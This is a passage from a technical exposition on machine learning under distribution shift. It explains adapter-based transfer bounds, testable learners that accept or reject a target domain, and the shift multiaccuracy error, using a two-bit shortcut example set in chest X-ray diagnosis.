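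Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, derive this effect from an assumption they call caulkability. They split the pre-trained model into a feature extractor and a head that turns features into predictions. The model is caulkable if some small function, the adapter, can be inserted between these two parts so that the model's output closely matches the true probability of each label in the target. The developer freezes both parts and fits only the adapter to the target labels.

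The guarantee depends on how complex the adapter has to be. Let $s$ be a number such that adapters with about $J$ free parameters can approximate the ideal one to within $J^{-s}$, so that a larger $s$ means an easier adapter. If the head's output changes at most in proportion to its input, the expected excess classification error is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$n^{-\frac{s}{2s+1}}.$$

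Reducing this quantity to 0.1 takes 1,000 target labels when $s = 1$ and about 215 when $s = 3$. A larger source sample therefore reduces the number of target labels required if it yields a model that needs only a simpler adapter.

Fukuchi and colleagues list how to train a model with this property as an open question. Their experiments test the premise more than the conclusion, because they vary the depth of the adapter but do not measure how many target labels each model needs. On the clipart images of Office-Home, a network with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar network with 26 million needed a deeper one. They found the same pattern when they attached image encoders of 86 and 303 million parameters to a language model.

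Whether an adapter can correct a model's reliance on a shortcut depends on what the frozen features contain. If they keep both bits of the two-bit example, an adapter can discard $A$ and pass on $C$. If they keep only $A$, as they may after alignment, the model is not caulkable, and its error would still be 50% even with an adapter fitted to a million target labels.

### Learners that may refuse

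A developer with no target labels at all could use a learner that recognises when it can't give a guarantee. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define such a learner. It receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. In the simplest setting, one classifier in the class labels both domains without error, and the learner must satisfy two conditions:

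- Soundness: with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target error of at most $\epsilon$.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

A learner that always rejects is sound, so completeness is needed to rule it out. But completeness only requires the learner to accept when the inputs have not shifted. It can reject every other target, including one on which its classifier would have made no errors.

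When no classifier is perfect in both domains, soundness allows a target error of up to a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid an error proportional to $\lambda$.

The test can compare moments, which are averages of products of measurements. If the source and target moments match up to a high enough order, the average squared difference between any two polynomials of limited degree is about the same in both domains, because that squared difference is itself a polynomial. The learner fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works for classes in which each classifier lies between two polynomials that are close together on average.

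The two-bit example shows why the order of the moments matters. If both bits are coded as $\pm 1$, each averages zero in both the source and the target, so a test on simple averages accepts. The product of the bits is $+1$ when they agree and $-1$ when they disagree, so its average is $0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$ in the source and $0.50 - 0.50 = 0$ in the target. A test that includes products of two measurements therefore rejects. Rejecting is reasonable because no learner can guarantee an error below 0.29 in both the C-world and the A-world.

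A related approach is to refuse individual inputs instead of the whole target. In the two-bit example, a classifier that abstains whenever the bits disagree would answer for half the target patients. It would err on 10% of them in the C-world and 5% in the A-world, compared with 0.6% in the source on inputs where the bits agree.

### The cost for linear classifiers

Klivans and colleagues designed their learners to avoid computing the divergence, which is intractable. The table lists the running times they prove for linear classifiers on $d$ measurements. The symbol $O$ omits constant factors, and $\tilde O$ also omits logarithmic factors.

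| Decision boundary | Source inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the origin | Log-concave, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction | Any | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| Anywhere | Standard normal | Some linear classifier fits both domains perfectly | $d^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$ |
| Anywhere | Standard normal, or $d$ independent fair bits | Any | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |

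The middle row improves on moment matching by also checking uncertain inputs. If the source data determine the boundary very precisely, only inputs close to it remain in doubt, so the learner rejects if too many target inputs are that close. If nearly all source labels are the same, they can't determine the boundary, so the learner uses moments to check that the rare label stays rare in the target.

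A polynomial running time can still be impractical. The learner in the top row needs a constant times $d^4/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ unlabelled target inputs. For 100 measurements, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 200 billion times the constant. For the bottom row, $1/\epsilon^2$ is already 100 at the same $\epsilon$. All three results restrict the source inputs but not the target. Chest X-rays are not normally distributed, so these results show what is possible in principle but do not give developers a test for deep networks.

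### Shift multiaccuracy

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the guarantee by giving the learner a different goal. The shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor $h$ is

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_T(h, f) - \varepsilon_S(f)\right].$$

This quantity is small if $h$ disagrees with each classifier $f$ on the target inputs at most about as often as $f$ errs in the source domain. Computing it requires source labels and target inputs but no target labels. The predictor $h$ may be randomised, in which case the probabilities are also taken over its random choices.

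The first of two inequalities turns this quantity into a bound on target error:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \mathrm{SMAE}(h) + \lambda.$$

The proof starts like the basic one, with $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the classifier with the lowest combined error. By definition, the disagreement $\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$ is at most $\varepsilon_S(h^*) + \mathrm{SMAE}(h)$, and the source and target errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

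The second inequality relates the new quantity to the earlier divergence for a fixed classifier, $d_h$, which is the largest increase in disagreement with $h$ from source to target:

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h) \le \mathrm{MAE}(h) + d_h, \qquad \mathrm{MAE}(h) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h,f) - \varepsilon_S(f)\right].$$

The multiaccuracy error $\mathrm{MAE}(h)$ depends only on the source domain; the concept comes from complexity theory and algorithmic fairness. The inequality holds because moving from source to target inputs raises the disagreement between $h$ and $f$ by at most $d_h$.

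Together, the inequalities give $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \mathrm{MAE}(h) + d_h + \lambda$. In place of the multiaccuracy error $\mathrm{MAE}(h)$, the older bound has the source error of $h$, which can't fall below the lowest source error in the class. The multiaccuracy error is zero, for example, for a predictor that draws its label at random with the source's probabilities for that input, because it disagrees with every $f$ exactly as often as the source labels do. The new bound therefore removes the lowest source error from the guarantee. If the shortcut in the two-bit example kept its strength in the target, the guarantee would drop from 0.15 to 0.10.

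### Hedging between the two bits

Consider predictors that give the shared value when the bits agree and follow $C$ with probability $p$ when they disagree. The worst competitor $f$ follows either $C$ or $A$. Following $C$, it disagrees with $h$ on a share $0.5\,(1-p)$ of the target and has a source error of 0.10. Following $A$, it disagrees on a share $0.5\,p$ and has a source error of 0.05. Hence

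$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h) = \max\{0.40 - 0.5\,p,\ 0.5\,p - 0.05\}.$$

Both expressions equal 0.175 at $p = 0.45$. With $\lambda = 0.20$, the bound is 0.375, and the true error in the C-world is $0.50 - 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.32$. The table compares this hedge with other predictors.

| Predictor | SMAE | C-world: bound (true error) | A-world: bound (true error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow $A$ | 0.40 | 0.60 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.05) |
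| Follow $C$ | 0.45 | 0.65 (0.10) | 0.55 (0.50) |
| Predict 1 if either bit is 1 | 0.425 | 0.625 (0.30) | 0.525 (0.275) |
| Draw the label with its source probability | 0.24 | 0.44 (0.37) | 0.34 (0.20) |
| Follow $C$ in 45% of disagreements | 0.175 | 0.375 (0.32) | 0.275 (0.25) |

Both randomised predictors have bounds below 0.5 in either world, unlike the other three. The hedge also comes close to 0.29, the lowest error any learner can guarantee in both worlds. In the C-world, however, following $C$ has the highest bound but the lowest true error, so the new bound ranks the predictors wrongly, as the older bounds do. Hedging is also less accurate if the shortcut holds, with a source error of about 7%, compared with 5% for following $A$.

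Under the hedge, identical patients can get different predictions, because a weighted coin toss decides whenever the bits disagree. Stavropoulos notes that randomisation may be unavoidable in general, but that standard techniques can replace it with a fixed rule when no single input is very common. That condition is plausible for X-rays but not for an example with only four inputs.

### Accepting a shortcut

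Stavropoulos redefines soundness for learners that may refuse, but keeps the same definition of completeness. If the learner accepts, its predictor must have a shift multiaccuracy error of at most $\epsilon$, so its target error is at most $\lambda + \epsilon$. The learner finds a predictor with a small multiaccuracy error on the source. It then compares moments that involve the predictor's output, and accepts only if they are nearly equal in the source and target domains.

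Achieving this stronger guarantee still takes the known running time of $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ for linear classifiers on normally distributed source inputs. Stavropoulos also proves a lower bound of $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor, for algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, such as gradient descent and moment matching.

In the two-bit example, no predictor has a shift multiaccuracy error below 0.175. A learner with a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.10$ and enough data must therefore reject. With a tolerance of 0.20, it could accept and return the hedge. Acceptance would then guarantee a target error of at most $\lambda + 0.20$, but $\lambda$ is still unknown and could be as high as 0.825.

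The learner can also accept without any sign that the predictor relies on a shortcut. Suppose the learner sees only features extracted by a network, and these keep $A$ but not $C$. $A$ equals 1 for half the patients in both domains, so the inputs have the same distribution and completeness requires the learner to accept. A predictor that follows $A$ 95% of the time has a shift multiaccuracy error of zero, so it meets the soundness condition for any $\epsilon$, yet its target error is 50%. The $\lambda + \epsilon$ guarantee still holds because $\lambda$ is 0.55 for these features, but the developer can't determine $\lambda$ without target labels.

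A rejection helps the developer choose which inputs to label. In the two-bit example, the hedge's shift multiaccuracy error stays at 0.175 because of two competitors, the classifier that follows $C$ and the one that follows $A$. The developer can send a radiologist inputs on which these two disagree, and ten labels are enough to choose between them.
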